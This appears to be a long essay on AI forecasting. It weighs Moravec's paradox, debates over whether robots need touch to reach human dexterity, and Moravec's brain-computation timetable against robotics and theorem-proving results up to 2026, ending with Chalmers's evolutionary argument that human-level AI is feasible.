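Progress since then has been fast. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot controllers, tracks five sets of tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% by November. Language models held the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. But most tasks on real robots remained unsolved, and the robots were still slow.

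### The dispute over touch

Several companies planned to train humanoid robots on huge numbers of videos of people working with their hands. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, made the best-known case against this approach in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He argued that it would fail because the videos leave out what the hands feel. Brooks has long held that evolutionarily old abilities are the hard ones for machines.

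A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. With numbed fingertips, the same person fumbled and took about four times as long, although the numbing did not affect their eyesight, muscles or knowledge of matches.

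Brooks also challenged the comparison with speech and vision, where more data worked well. He argued that those successes depended on engineers having already found good ways to capture and prepare the signal. For example, speech recognisers start from the energy at each pitch, and image networks had sliding filters built in. Engineers have no such tradition for touch, and no large store of touch recordings.

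People who expect scale to be enough reply that a robot can get much of this information in other ways. A wrist camera can show a sponge flattening or a cup starting to slip, and the load on the motors indicates how hard the fingers are pressing. Generalist AI reports that its models improve predictably with more hours of robot data, as language models did with more text. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence found that videos of people became useful once a model had trained on enough varied robot data. In its tests, adding these videos nearly doubled the model's performance in some situations that only they covered. Physical Intelligence's robot also turned a key in a lock, which Holson had considered extremely difficult without force sensing.

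Part of Brooks's argument looks weaker now. Wav2vec 2.0, one of the speech recognisers that matched people on clean recordings, learned from raw sound waves, and many recent vision models have dropped the sliding filters. With enough touch data, a network could probably learn how to prepare it. The lack of data is a more serious problem, because there is no store of touch data comparable to what the internet provides for text and images.

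The evidence is mixed on whether robots need a sense of touch. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the few robots that handle varied goods reliably in commercial use, has force sensors, and Amazon advertises its sense of touch. But Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold improvement in the leading system's odds within three months. Those odds measure how the system compares with others, not how often it succeeds. Still, the jump coincided with better general-purpose models, which neither Brooks nor the companies collecting robot data had counted on.

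Johansson's experiment may be the best guide to what touch contributes. The person with numb fingers eventually lit the match. Robots that rely mainly on cameras can likewise turn keys and thread laces, but at about a fifth of human speed and with many failures. Slow motors and cautious programming may explain some of the slowness and failures, so the clearest test of Brooks's claim would be whether a robot without touch sensors could button an unfamiliar shirt as quickly and reliably as a person.

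## Does an ability's evolutionary age predict when machines match it?

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but robots still struggle to screw in a light bulb. This illustrates Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at tasks people find hard, such as calculation, and bad at perception and movement, which people find easy. The psychologist Steven Pinker shortened it in 1994 to "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", as *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* recounts.

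The usual explanation is that perception and movement are much older than reasoning, so natural selection has had longer to improve them. If that is right, forecasters could use an ability's age to predict how long machines will take to match it.

### Three versions of the explanation

Rodney Brooks based his version on the history of life. In a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, he noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and fish about 550 million years ago, while writing is only about 5,000 years old and expert knowledge a few hundred. He concluded that language, problem-solving and reason must be fairly simple once an animal can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. He therefore argued that engineers should start with simple robots that work in the real world and add abilities from there.

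The dates support this less well than they seem to. There were no animals for almost 3 billion of those 3.5 billion years, so if time spent indicates difficulty, the cell was the hardest part to evolve. Brooks also claims only that reason is simple for a creature that can already sense and act, so it might be very hard for a machine that can't.

Hans Moravec made a stronger claim in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience", while abstract thought is a trick "perhaps less than 100 thousand years old" that people have not yet mastered. Both numbers are questionable, since nervous systems are at most about 750 million years old on current estimates, and apes save tools for the next day, which suggests that planning is far older than 100,000 years. But perception is much older than abstract thought on any dating.

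The idea came from robotics work in the early 1970s, which Moravec (1991) described in *The Universal Robot*. Researchers connected cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. The best of the resulting robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec thought that people underrate seeing and moving because everyone can do them, and overrate reasoning because nothing could compete with humans at it until computers arrived. In the 19th century, William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, with every digit after the 527th wrong, while a computer calculated more than a billion digits in 1989.

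Moravec therefore held that reasoning is easier than perception "in an absolute sense", not just for creatures that can already perceive. On his view, machines could become good at reasoning while remaining bad at all the abilities that evolved earlier, which is roughly what happened.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that an ability's age alone doesn't predict how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil proposed that an ability is hard for machines if it is old and has also mattered greatly for survival and reproduction throughout that time. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Communication doesn't meet the second, because being good at it helps little when everyone else is bad at it.

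Erdil added that plentiful training data can make up for worse methods. Evolution has given the brain very efficient ways of learning to see and move, but a machine can learn from far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. Machines should match an ability early if evolution has done little to refine it or if data are abundant. Language is fairly new and people have written down vast amounts of it, so Erdil was not surprised that fluent chatbots arrived before capable robots.

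Nobody can measure past selection pressure directly, so he suggested using differences between people as a rough guide. Selection tends to remove variation in abilities that matter for survival. No one's metabolism is ten times more efficient than average, but some mathematicians may be ten times more productive than their colleagues. If the best people far outperform the typical person with the same training, machines should match the ability relatively soon.

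This argument assumes that more time produces better designs. Erdil acknowledges that if evolution found a near-optimal design quickly, hundreds of millions of further years would have added little. Nilsson and Pelger's estimate that an eye could evolve in 364,000 generations shows that this is possible for an organ, but the estimate does not cover the brain circuits that interpret the eye's signals.

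### Eight abilities compared

The table lists eight abilities from oldest to youngest.

| Ability | Evolutionary or historical age | Year matched | Test and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | At least 518 million years (eyes) | 2015 | ImageNet; one trained person |
| Running | 365 million years (legs) | April 2026 | Half-marathon; the world record holder |
| Fine work with the hands | At least 55 million years (grasping) | Not yet | Household tasks; ordinary adults |
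| Transcribing conversation | At least 135,000 years (language) | 2017 | Switchboard; IBM's best transcriber |
| Arithmetic | About 5,000 years (written numbers) | 1950s | Ten-digit multiplication; people without paper |
| Go | At least 2,500 years | 2016 | Match against Lee Sedol |
| Proving theorems | About 2,400 years | May 2026 | Open problems; mathematicians who had tried them |
| Chess | About 1,500 years | 1997 | Match against Garry Kasparov |

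If older abilities take machines longer, the latest years should be at the top and the earliest at the bottom. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to +1. Here +1 would mean machines had matched the abilities in exact order from youngest to oldest. The correlation is 0.21, and shuffling the years at random would produce one at least that high about 30% of the time.

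However, the correlation depends heavily on the choice of tests. If the vision row used BabyVision, the set of puzzles about tracking and counting, instead of ImageNet, the correlation would rise to 0.60. Vision would then count as unmatched, because the best model in July 2026 was still a few points behind adults on BabyVision. If the theorem row also used textbook theorems in logic and geometry, which programs could prove about as well as freshmen by the early 1970s, the correlation would be 0.79, which is statistically significant by the usual test. Both substitutions are reasonable, and neither changes the evolutionary ages of the abilities.

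Assigning ages to abilities involves similar choices. Transcription could count as 135,000 years old, because it needs language, or as more than 400 million years old, because it needs an ear. The table covers only a few abilities, chosen because they are famous or well measured, so it cannot show whether age has a moderate effect or none.

One clear exception is enough to rule out a strict rule that machines match older abilities later. Legs are several times older than grasping hands, yet robots matched people at running first. Recognizing objects is a much older ability than playing Go, yet machines named objects as accurately as a trained person a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Chess and Go are both too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for either, but machines matched the best players 19 years apart.

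### Erdil's predictions after two years

Erdil listed the kinds of work he expected AI to automate, partly or fully, before other kinds, so his version is easier to test than the earlier ones.

| Prediction, December 2024 | Evidence by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early: abstract parts of mathematics and research | Models prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, but they did badly on the one careful test of inventing an AI training method |
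| Early: software engineering | Models often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours |
| Early: art that needs no physical skill | The best model matches freelancers on 41% of varied projects, including design and animation |
| Early: parts of senior management that can be done remotely | No good test |
| Late: car mechanics, plumbers, surgeons | Robots still fail at simpler work, such as tying a rubbish bag |

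The predicted order looks right so far. Mathematics is the clearest success, followed closely by software, and nothing suggests that robots are close to replacing plumbers. Research is a partial success, because Erdil limited the prediction to the abstract reasoning it involves and models are still weak at deciding which experiments are worth running.

Someone who knew nothing about evolution could have predicted much the same order from recent trends. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, three months before these predictions, and models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming. But not everyone expected this order. Erdil notes in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that a well-known 2023 study of jobs and language models treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would resist automation. His theory implied the opposite, and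 he was right at least in mathematics.

In the same article, he explains why he distrusts predictions based on what AI can currently do. A 2016 list of AI's abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text. Economists who relied on such lists expected future AI to be a better version of the AI they knew.

Erdil gave no dates, so his predictions could fail only if the order was wrong. The test is also unfinished. If general-purpose models' ability to control robots keeps improving at its 2026 pace, manual work could follow so soon after office work that the order hardly matters.

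*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied Erdil's ideas to the whole American labour market. Three language models rated more than 19,000 work tasks from 0 to 2 on variation between people, abundance of data, reliance on know-how that is hard to put into words, and the brain's advantage in efficiency. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as least exposed. The results show what the theory implies across many jobs but don't test it, because Schaal compared the ratings with other researchers' ratings rather than with what AI systems could do. The models' instructions also gave software debugging as an example of a task with plentiful data, which may have influenced the results.

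### Narayanan's objections

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox and its evolutionary explanation. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. This selection inevitably makes it look as if tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa.

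Two benchmarks give some idea of what a less selective sample would show. *CogToM* (2026) tests whether language models can work out what other people see, believe and want. It compares the models' accuracy on each type of question with how often two human experts agreed on the answer, a rough measure of how easy the question is for people. The two figures were similar for most types. But on some types where the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, the models were right only 30% to 80% of the time. They did worst on questions about perception.

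*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 computer tasks, such as claiming expenses, that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, completed 20.6% of them, and success fell almost to zero on the longest. The tasks that take people longest were also hard for machines, which is the reverse of what the paradox predicts. However, many tasks that people found easy were hard for the models too, often because the models missed a message that arrived halfway through or guessed instead of asking the user.

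Both results support Narayanan. Across a broad set of tasks, what is hard for people tends to be hard for machines, and the paradox describes exceptions. But neither benchmark includes physical work, where Moravec and Erdil would expect most of the exceptions to be. The paradox's defenders can also reply that forecasters want to know about valuable tasks that machines cannot yet do, and don't need a rule that also covers noughts and crosses.

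Tasks can also move between Narayanan's groups. At the start of 2026, Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the local smoothing conjecture were hard for both people and machines. By the end of October, OpenAI's models had disproved the first and proved the second, so both are now good examples of the paradox.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill. Moravec was thinking of programs that worked out how to stack blocks, which failed outside small worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about law or medicine needs common sense, which is easy for people and hard for machines. He suggests that learning abstract reasoning may require abilities that evolved much earlier.

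Moravec grouped common sense with perception as something machines were bad at, and complained in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Language models have since acquired a good deal of common sense from text, despite having no bodies and poor vision. In January 2026, six months after AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best model on the BabyVision benchmark still usually miscounted the blocks in a pile. Advanced reasoning evidently does not require a child's ability to see. It may still depend indirectly on older abilities, because the people who wrote the text had them.

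In his January 2026 essay, Narayanan wrote that reasoning good enough to replace human expertise in open-ended fields, such as law and scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". He also called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, though he allowed that a breakthrough could come at any time. The mathematical results since May are superhuman by any ordinary standard, so his claim that such reasoning is a myth has failed in at least one field. His claim about open-ended fields has held up better. In October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, and the best model's work was worse than a freelancer's on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. But scores on that index have risen so fast that this claim may not hold for long either.

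Narayanan's own explanation for the limits of machine reasoning held up well. He suggested that AI is good at chess and bad at legal argument because a program can check a chess result at once, while nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. The breakthrough came in mathematics, where checking a proof is much more like checking a chess result than grading a legal argument.

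Narayanan's last objection is that the paradox did not help people foresee the breakthrough in computer vision. Before 2012, people cited vision as a standard example of a problem that was easy for people and hard for machines. AlexNet's success that year was sudden, although most of the ideas behind it dated from the 1980s. Narayanan worries that people who think robotics must progress slowly for deep evolutionary reasons are taking false comfort. Machines did match people at vision after arithmetic and chess, as the theory predicts, but someone in 2011 who knew only how long ago eyes evolved could not have predicted whether that would take four years or forty.

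### Data, checking, simulation and money

Several factors besides evolutionary age might explain the order in which machines have matched people, including the amount of training data. On *HueManity*, the test with letters hidden in coloured dots, an old network design trained on such patterns read nearly all the easier ones, while the best general-purpose model read only a third. Both were tested on the same ability, so its age can't explain the difference, most of which probably came from training.

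Another factor, checkable answers, explains the progress in games, proofs and much of programming. It does not explain the rise on the Remote Labor Index, where human judges have to assess each project, or early chess programs, which did not learn from results.

Ease of simulation best explains why robots have progressed faster at running than at handling objects. If older abilities took machines longer to match, running should have come later, because legs evolved first. But walking is much easier to simulate than handling objects, so robots can practise it with far fewer resources.

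Funding also affects the pace of progress. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* attributes part of the slow progress in robotics to its having fewer resources than the rest of AI. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because investors prefer fields where they expect results. Investment in one field can also benefit another. In 2026 some of the best robot controllers were language models that companies had developed mainly for other purposes.

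Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, suggested another factor in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). For some tasks, a machine is useful only if it almost never fails. Karpathy called progress on these tasks a "march of nines", because going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Waymo gave him a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, but reliable driverless taxis took many more years. A theorem-proving model can be useful with a 6% success rate if a program can reject its wrong proofs. Physical work usually requires higher reliability, whatever its evolutionary age. Patel replied that much of the delay in self-driving came from developing basic perception, which newer models acquire from general training, so other uses of AI may not take as long.

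These explanations overlap with the evolutionary one. People perform old skills without thinking and can rarely describe them, so there are few written records of how to do them. Most old skills are also physical, so they are harder to simulate and mistakes do more damage. An ability's age could therefore predict slow progress fairly well even if evolution's refinements did not directly affect how hard a task is for a machine.

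Training robots on more data could in principle separate the two explanations, but nobody has collected enough. If the problem is a lack of data, robots should approach human dexterity once they have as many hours of varied practice as speech recognisers have of recorded speech. If evolution has given people much better ways to learn movement, robots should still lag behind with that much data.

The other factors have a practical advantage for forecasting because forecasters can see them change. A company can get more data, build a better simulator or find a way to check answers. An ability's evolutionary age doesn't change, so forecasters can't use it to tell when a slow field is about to speed up.

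### What machines inherit from people

Comparing evolutionary time with engineering time also assumes that evolution and engineers solved the same problem, but engineers often started from what evolution had already produced. AlexNet learned to recognise dogs from photographs that people had labelled. Whisper learned from transcripts that people had usually made or corrected by listening. Language models begin by imitating text, and most robots that handle objects begin by imitating human operators. According to this inheritance objection, machines matched these abilities quickly because they copied them, and copying an ability quickly is weak evidence of how hard it was to invent.

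In the same interview, Karpathy said that AI companies are making "ghosts" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built in most of that skill. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but Karpathy called pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a "crappy evolution" that gives the model a workable starting point.

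Patel objected that pre-training supplies knowledge, while evolution must mostly supply a way of learning, because the human genome is far too small to hold the strength of every connection in the brain. Karpathy answered that during pre-training a model memorises facts but also picks up general methods for solving problems and for learning from examples in a prompt. He thought the memorised facts might hold models back by making them rely too much on what is already on the internet.

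The following month, in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, told Patel that what people inherit from evolution depends on the ability. He thought there was a strong case that people are born with a great deal of what they need for vision, hearing and movement. He said that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. Robots can become dexterous through huge amounts of simulated training, he said, but learning a new physical skill in the real world as quickly as a person does seemed "very out of reach".

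Language, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them as it did for older abilities. Yet Sutskever noted that people learn them from far less data than models need. He inferred that people also have a better general method of learning that doesn't depend on a skill's age. If so, the gap in learning efficiency should appear for new abilities as well as old ones. The evidence on speech and games fits this, since Whisper and AlphaZero both needed far more practice than any person gets.

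*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* dismisses comparisons between pre-training and evolution as "seat-of-the-pants speculation". That describes the evidence fairly, because neither Karpathy nor Sutskever offered measurements. One could roughly test Sutskever's idea by comparing how much practice people and machines need for many skills of different evolutionary ages. If evolution's head start matters, the machines' disadvantage should be largest for the oldest skills.

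The inheritance objection only partly weakens the claim that AI is retracing evolution at high speed. AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone, and robots learned to walk in simulators without copying anyone's gait. The proofs of 2026 go beyond anything in the models' training text. Mathematicians also inherit their subject from teachers and books, and nobody thinks this makes their theorems less impressive.

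What machines inherit from people matters to forecasters mainly because it is uneven. People have left a huge record of what they say, write and prove, but almost none of what their fingers feel. Machines can start from a record where one exists, but otherwise they need a good simulator or a great deal of practice in the real world.

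## Moravec's timetable from animal brains

Besides ranking abilities by age, Hans Moravec used animal brains to predict when machines would match people. He estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, then projected when a computer that powerful would be cheap. As milestones along the way, he used animals whose brains would take less computing power to match. His hardware forecast has been almost exactly right, but robots are well short of the abilities he expected by now.

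### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers understood well enough to program. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. As Moravec (1998) explains in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, about a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports about ten times a second whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

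1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which makes it worth 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. One instruction is roughly one FLOP.

This comes to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that do the same job as a group of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

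The multiplication by 100,000 is the weak step, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. In *Robots, After All* (2003), Moravec called it a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would reduce the estimate to 1 million MIPS.

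Moravec thought chess supported the higher figure. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each one. At chess, then, the machine matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. Kasparov was nearly Deep Blue's equal, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But nobody had measured that fraction. One three-hundredth would have been just as plausible, and would make the estimate of the brain's power ten times higher.

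### How the estimate and the date moved

By 1998 Moravec had been making such estimates for more than 20 years. The table follows the account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| Year | Method | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Counting switching operations in brains and circuits | 1 trillion | A project costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
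| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by neurons | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's predicted date slipped by more than 40 years, mostly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine. In 1974 he assumed that the cost of electronics would fall a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the hundredfold rise in his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain explains about ten years of the delay, and the cut in budget from billions of dollars to $1,000 explains about 30. Between 1988 and 1998 he raised his estimate tenfold and cut the budget tenfold, yet the date hardly moved, because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he expected.

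At first Moravec's colleagues found him far too pessimistic. Computers in AI laboratories ran at about 1 MIPS, and many researchers thought that was enough. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec argued that they were a million times too slow, that the gap was distorting the field, and that engineers could close it in about ten years. His supervisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough, and that with the ideas of the time even a billion times more power might not be enough.

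McCarthy also proposed a test of Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and lacked only speed. By Moravec's own figures, the laboratory's computer could fully process one large picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and he had already used several times that much computer time. If he lacked only speed, he should have been able to show one picture that the computer had interpreted, however slowly.

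McCarthy was right that nobody had such a program. But the programs that eventually recognised objects learned to do so through training, and AlexNet's training would have taken a 1-MIPS computer about 16,000 years. Researchers can run a finished program on a slow machine, but they can't use that machine to develop it by training. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec later conceded that the belief that hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous for sensing" because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

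Moravec also responded to the objection that 50 years of AI research had barely produced insect-level abilities. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), computers became far cheaper between the 1960s and 1990, but the money available for each one fell just as fast, from about $10 million to about $10,000. The computing power available to a typical AI program therefore stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he considered insect level, for 30 years. After 1990 it doubled every year. On this view, slow progress in the early decades is little guide to how fast AI advances once its hardware improves.

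### Ten million times faster than evolution

Moravec predicted abilities from hardware by assuming that a computer as powerful as an animal's brain could do what the animal does, once programmers had caught up with the hardware. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots. The table takes its computing power figures from his 2008 Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*, and its dates from both that article and *Robots, After All*.

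| Robot's mind | MIPS | What it adds | Date given in 2003 | Date given in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 20,000 | Fixed programs for almost any simple chore | 2020 | 2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learning from success and failure | About 2033 | None |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearsing a task in a mental simulation | About 2043 | None |
| Human | 100 million | Abstract reasoning | About 2053 | 2040 |

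The later article gives earlier dates, probably because it updates an older version of *Rise of the Robots*, written when the fastest desktop computers ran at 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec reached the same dates by a second method. In 2003 he put the first nervous systems at 550 million years ago and the first brains as capable as a guppy's about 200 million years later. Self-contained robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, ten million times faster. At that speed, the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry would take 35 years, until about 2038, and the full 550 million years would take 55.

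Growth rates give a similar ratio. In *Robots*, an undated talk, Moravec estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian period, while the processing power of robot controllers doubled every year or two. By these estimates, robot controllers doubled 7.5 million to 15 million times as fast.

Both calculations are less firm than their agreement suggests. Doubling every 15 million years for 550 million years gives about 37 doublings, or growth of 100 billion times, so the first nervous system would have had about one neuron. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) proposes a doubling time of 30 million years, though it calls this a huge oversimplification. With that figure, the first animals would already have needed a quarter of a million neurons, and computers would be advancing 15 to 30 million times as fast as evolution.

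The figure of 20 years of robotics depends on the starting date. In the undated talk, Moravec compared the first computer-controlled robots, from about 1970, to the first animals with nervous systems, and put guppy-like robots at 2000. Robotics then took 30 years to cover the same 200 million years of evolution, and at that pace robots would reach human level in about 2052 instead of 2038. Both versions also make the doubtful assumption that the time evolution took for each step measures how hard that step is for engineers.

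### Rungs and neurons

Online discussions of AI forecasting have since commonly used a simpler ladder, in which each tenfold increase in computation moves AI up one rung, from insect to fish, rat, crow, monkey and human. The rungs correspond roughly to neuron counts. *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (2019) gives the figures for the bee, rat, human, elephant and whale.

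| Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Bee | 1 million |
| Zebrafish | About 10 million |
| Rat | 103 million |
| Raven | About 2 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | About 6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 207 billion |
| Sperm whale | 250 billion |

People use this ladder to warn that AI could look unimpressive until shortly before it matches humans. If the computation used to train leading models doubles every six months, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so a machine with the mind of a rat would come only five years before one with the mind of a human.

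Elephants and whales are the obvious problem for a timetable based on brain size, because their brains are larger than ours. In 1976 Moravec took this as evidence of their intelligence and wrote that humans were probably not the most intelligent animals individually, and that we owe our success to culture. McCarthy replied that humans probably are the most intelligent individually.

A common fix is to count only neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of the planning and reasoning in mammals. An elephant has about 5.6 billion of these and a person about 16 billion. But by one estimate the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion, so people still wouldn't rank first.

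Ranking brains by size, as Moravec did from 1998, also works poorly for birds. *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019) gives about 7,000 neurons per milligram of brain for elephants, 25,000 for humans and up to 200,000 for birds, which need to stay light enough to fly. A small crow can therefore have as many neurons as a monkey with a much larger brain, but Moravec's conversion of 50,000 MIPS per gram would rank the crow far below the monkey.

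A deeper objection is that animals can't be ranked on a single scale. The Conversation's *All animal intelligence was shaped by just 5 leaps in brain evolution* describes different types of brain that suit different lives. A bee can fly and navigate as soon as its wings dry, while a human baby can't walk for a year. AI fits on such a scale even less well. *GPT-175bee* jokingly measures language models in bees, counting a billion connections per bee. By that measure, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, equals 175 bees, and a human neocortex equals 140,000. In 2020, GPT-3 could write fluent English, which neither a swarm of bees nor a crow can do, but it couldn't navigate to a flower.

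### The forecast in 2026

In 1998, Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations a second, before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, performs about that many. It went on sale in 2025 for $2,000, which is about $1,000 in 1998 money.

He was wrong about memory, however. He estimated that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes, and expected computers to keep gaining a megabyte of memory for every MIPS of speed, as they always had. The card has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less than his estimate for the brain.

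Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power may also be wrong. In a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Joe Carlsmith found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, so a brain might equal between a tenth of a gaming card and a thousand cards. In his summary of the report, he also questions whether a brain has an "equivalent" in FLOP at all, and compares this to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. The uncertainty no longer matters much for the largest AI developers, because a cluster of 100,000 such cards would have a hundred times the computing power at the top of his range.

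The abilities did not arrive when Moravec predicted. He wrote in 2008 that lizard-like robots would be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish by 2010. By his measure, the best desktop computers of 2008 already had more than enough computing power to match a lizard. Yet in July 2026 one of the most advanced humanoids tied a rubbish bag successfully only 44% of the time.

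In the same article, Moravec wrote that his view would be undermined if robots still lacked some skills after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. Handling household objects now looks like such a skill. He thought such a gap would point to some fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack. The rapid progress of robots during 2026 makes that explanation unlikely, and a shortage of training data seems a better one. But the gap does mean that computing power alone did not determine how quickly robots gained skills.

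Theorem-proving departs even further from Moravec's timetable, which puts abstract reasoning in the last generation of robots, after generations comparable to a lizard, a mouse and a monkey. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, when robots still lacked a mouse's agility.

Moravec's best-known image fits these events much better than his timetable does. In the 1998 paper he pictured human abilities as a landscape and growing computer power as a flood. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, which were under water by the 1950s. Chess and theorem-proving are in the foothills. The highest peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected the water to cover by about 2048. An ability's height depends on how long it has mattered for survival, so the water covers mathematics long before it covers the skills of a mouse.

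Moravec reconciled the two pictures by expecting reasoning programs to develop separately from robots, and engineers to combine them at the end. Engineers are now combining them much earlier, using language models that can do advanced mathematics to steer robots that are still clumsy. He also placed social interaction among the last peaks the flood would cover, but chatbots could hold a conversation on almost any subject years before robots could reliably use a key.

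The biggest gap in the forecast is training. The figure of 100 million MIPS covers the power needed to run a finished mind, but not the computation needed to produce one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has extended this criticism to biological forecasts in general. Moravec did expect factories to train robots on supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in each robot, and then copy the result. Training a human-level robot for a year on such a machine would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Google used roughly 16 times as much in 2023 to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which could pass many written exams but could not have done the physical tasks a lizard can.

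## The argument that evolution shows AI to be feasible

Moravec also made a more modest argument, that evolution shows engineers can build human-level AI. Unlike his timetable, this argument doesn't depend on estimates of how much brains compute. In 1976 he compared intelligence with flight. Long before people managed heavier-than-air flight, birds, bats and insects showed that it was possible.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

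1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a ban prevents it.

"Human-level" here means at least as intelligent overall as an average person, which is a much broader claim than matching people on a test.

The second premise rests on evolution's lack of foresight. Evolution tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, whereas engineers can plan, use theories and abandon a bad design. If an unintelligent process can produce intelligence, intelligent people should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers accepts that a critic could reject this by arguing that evolution needed enormous luck.

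### Two versions of the argument

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) found two arguments behind Chalmers's second premise. Both assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra premise | If intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers | Computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection |
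| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level AI before long, by whatever method | Engineers will be able to evolve human-level AI inside a computer before long |

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs, tests them, and copies the best ones with random changes. This version of the argument relies on a great deal of computing power rather than on engineers' ingenuity.

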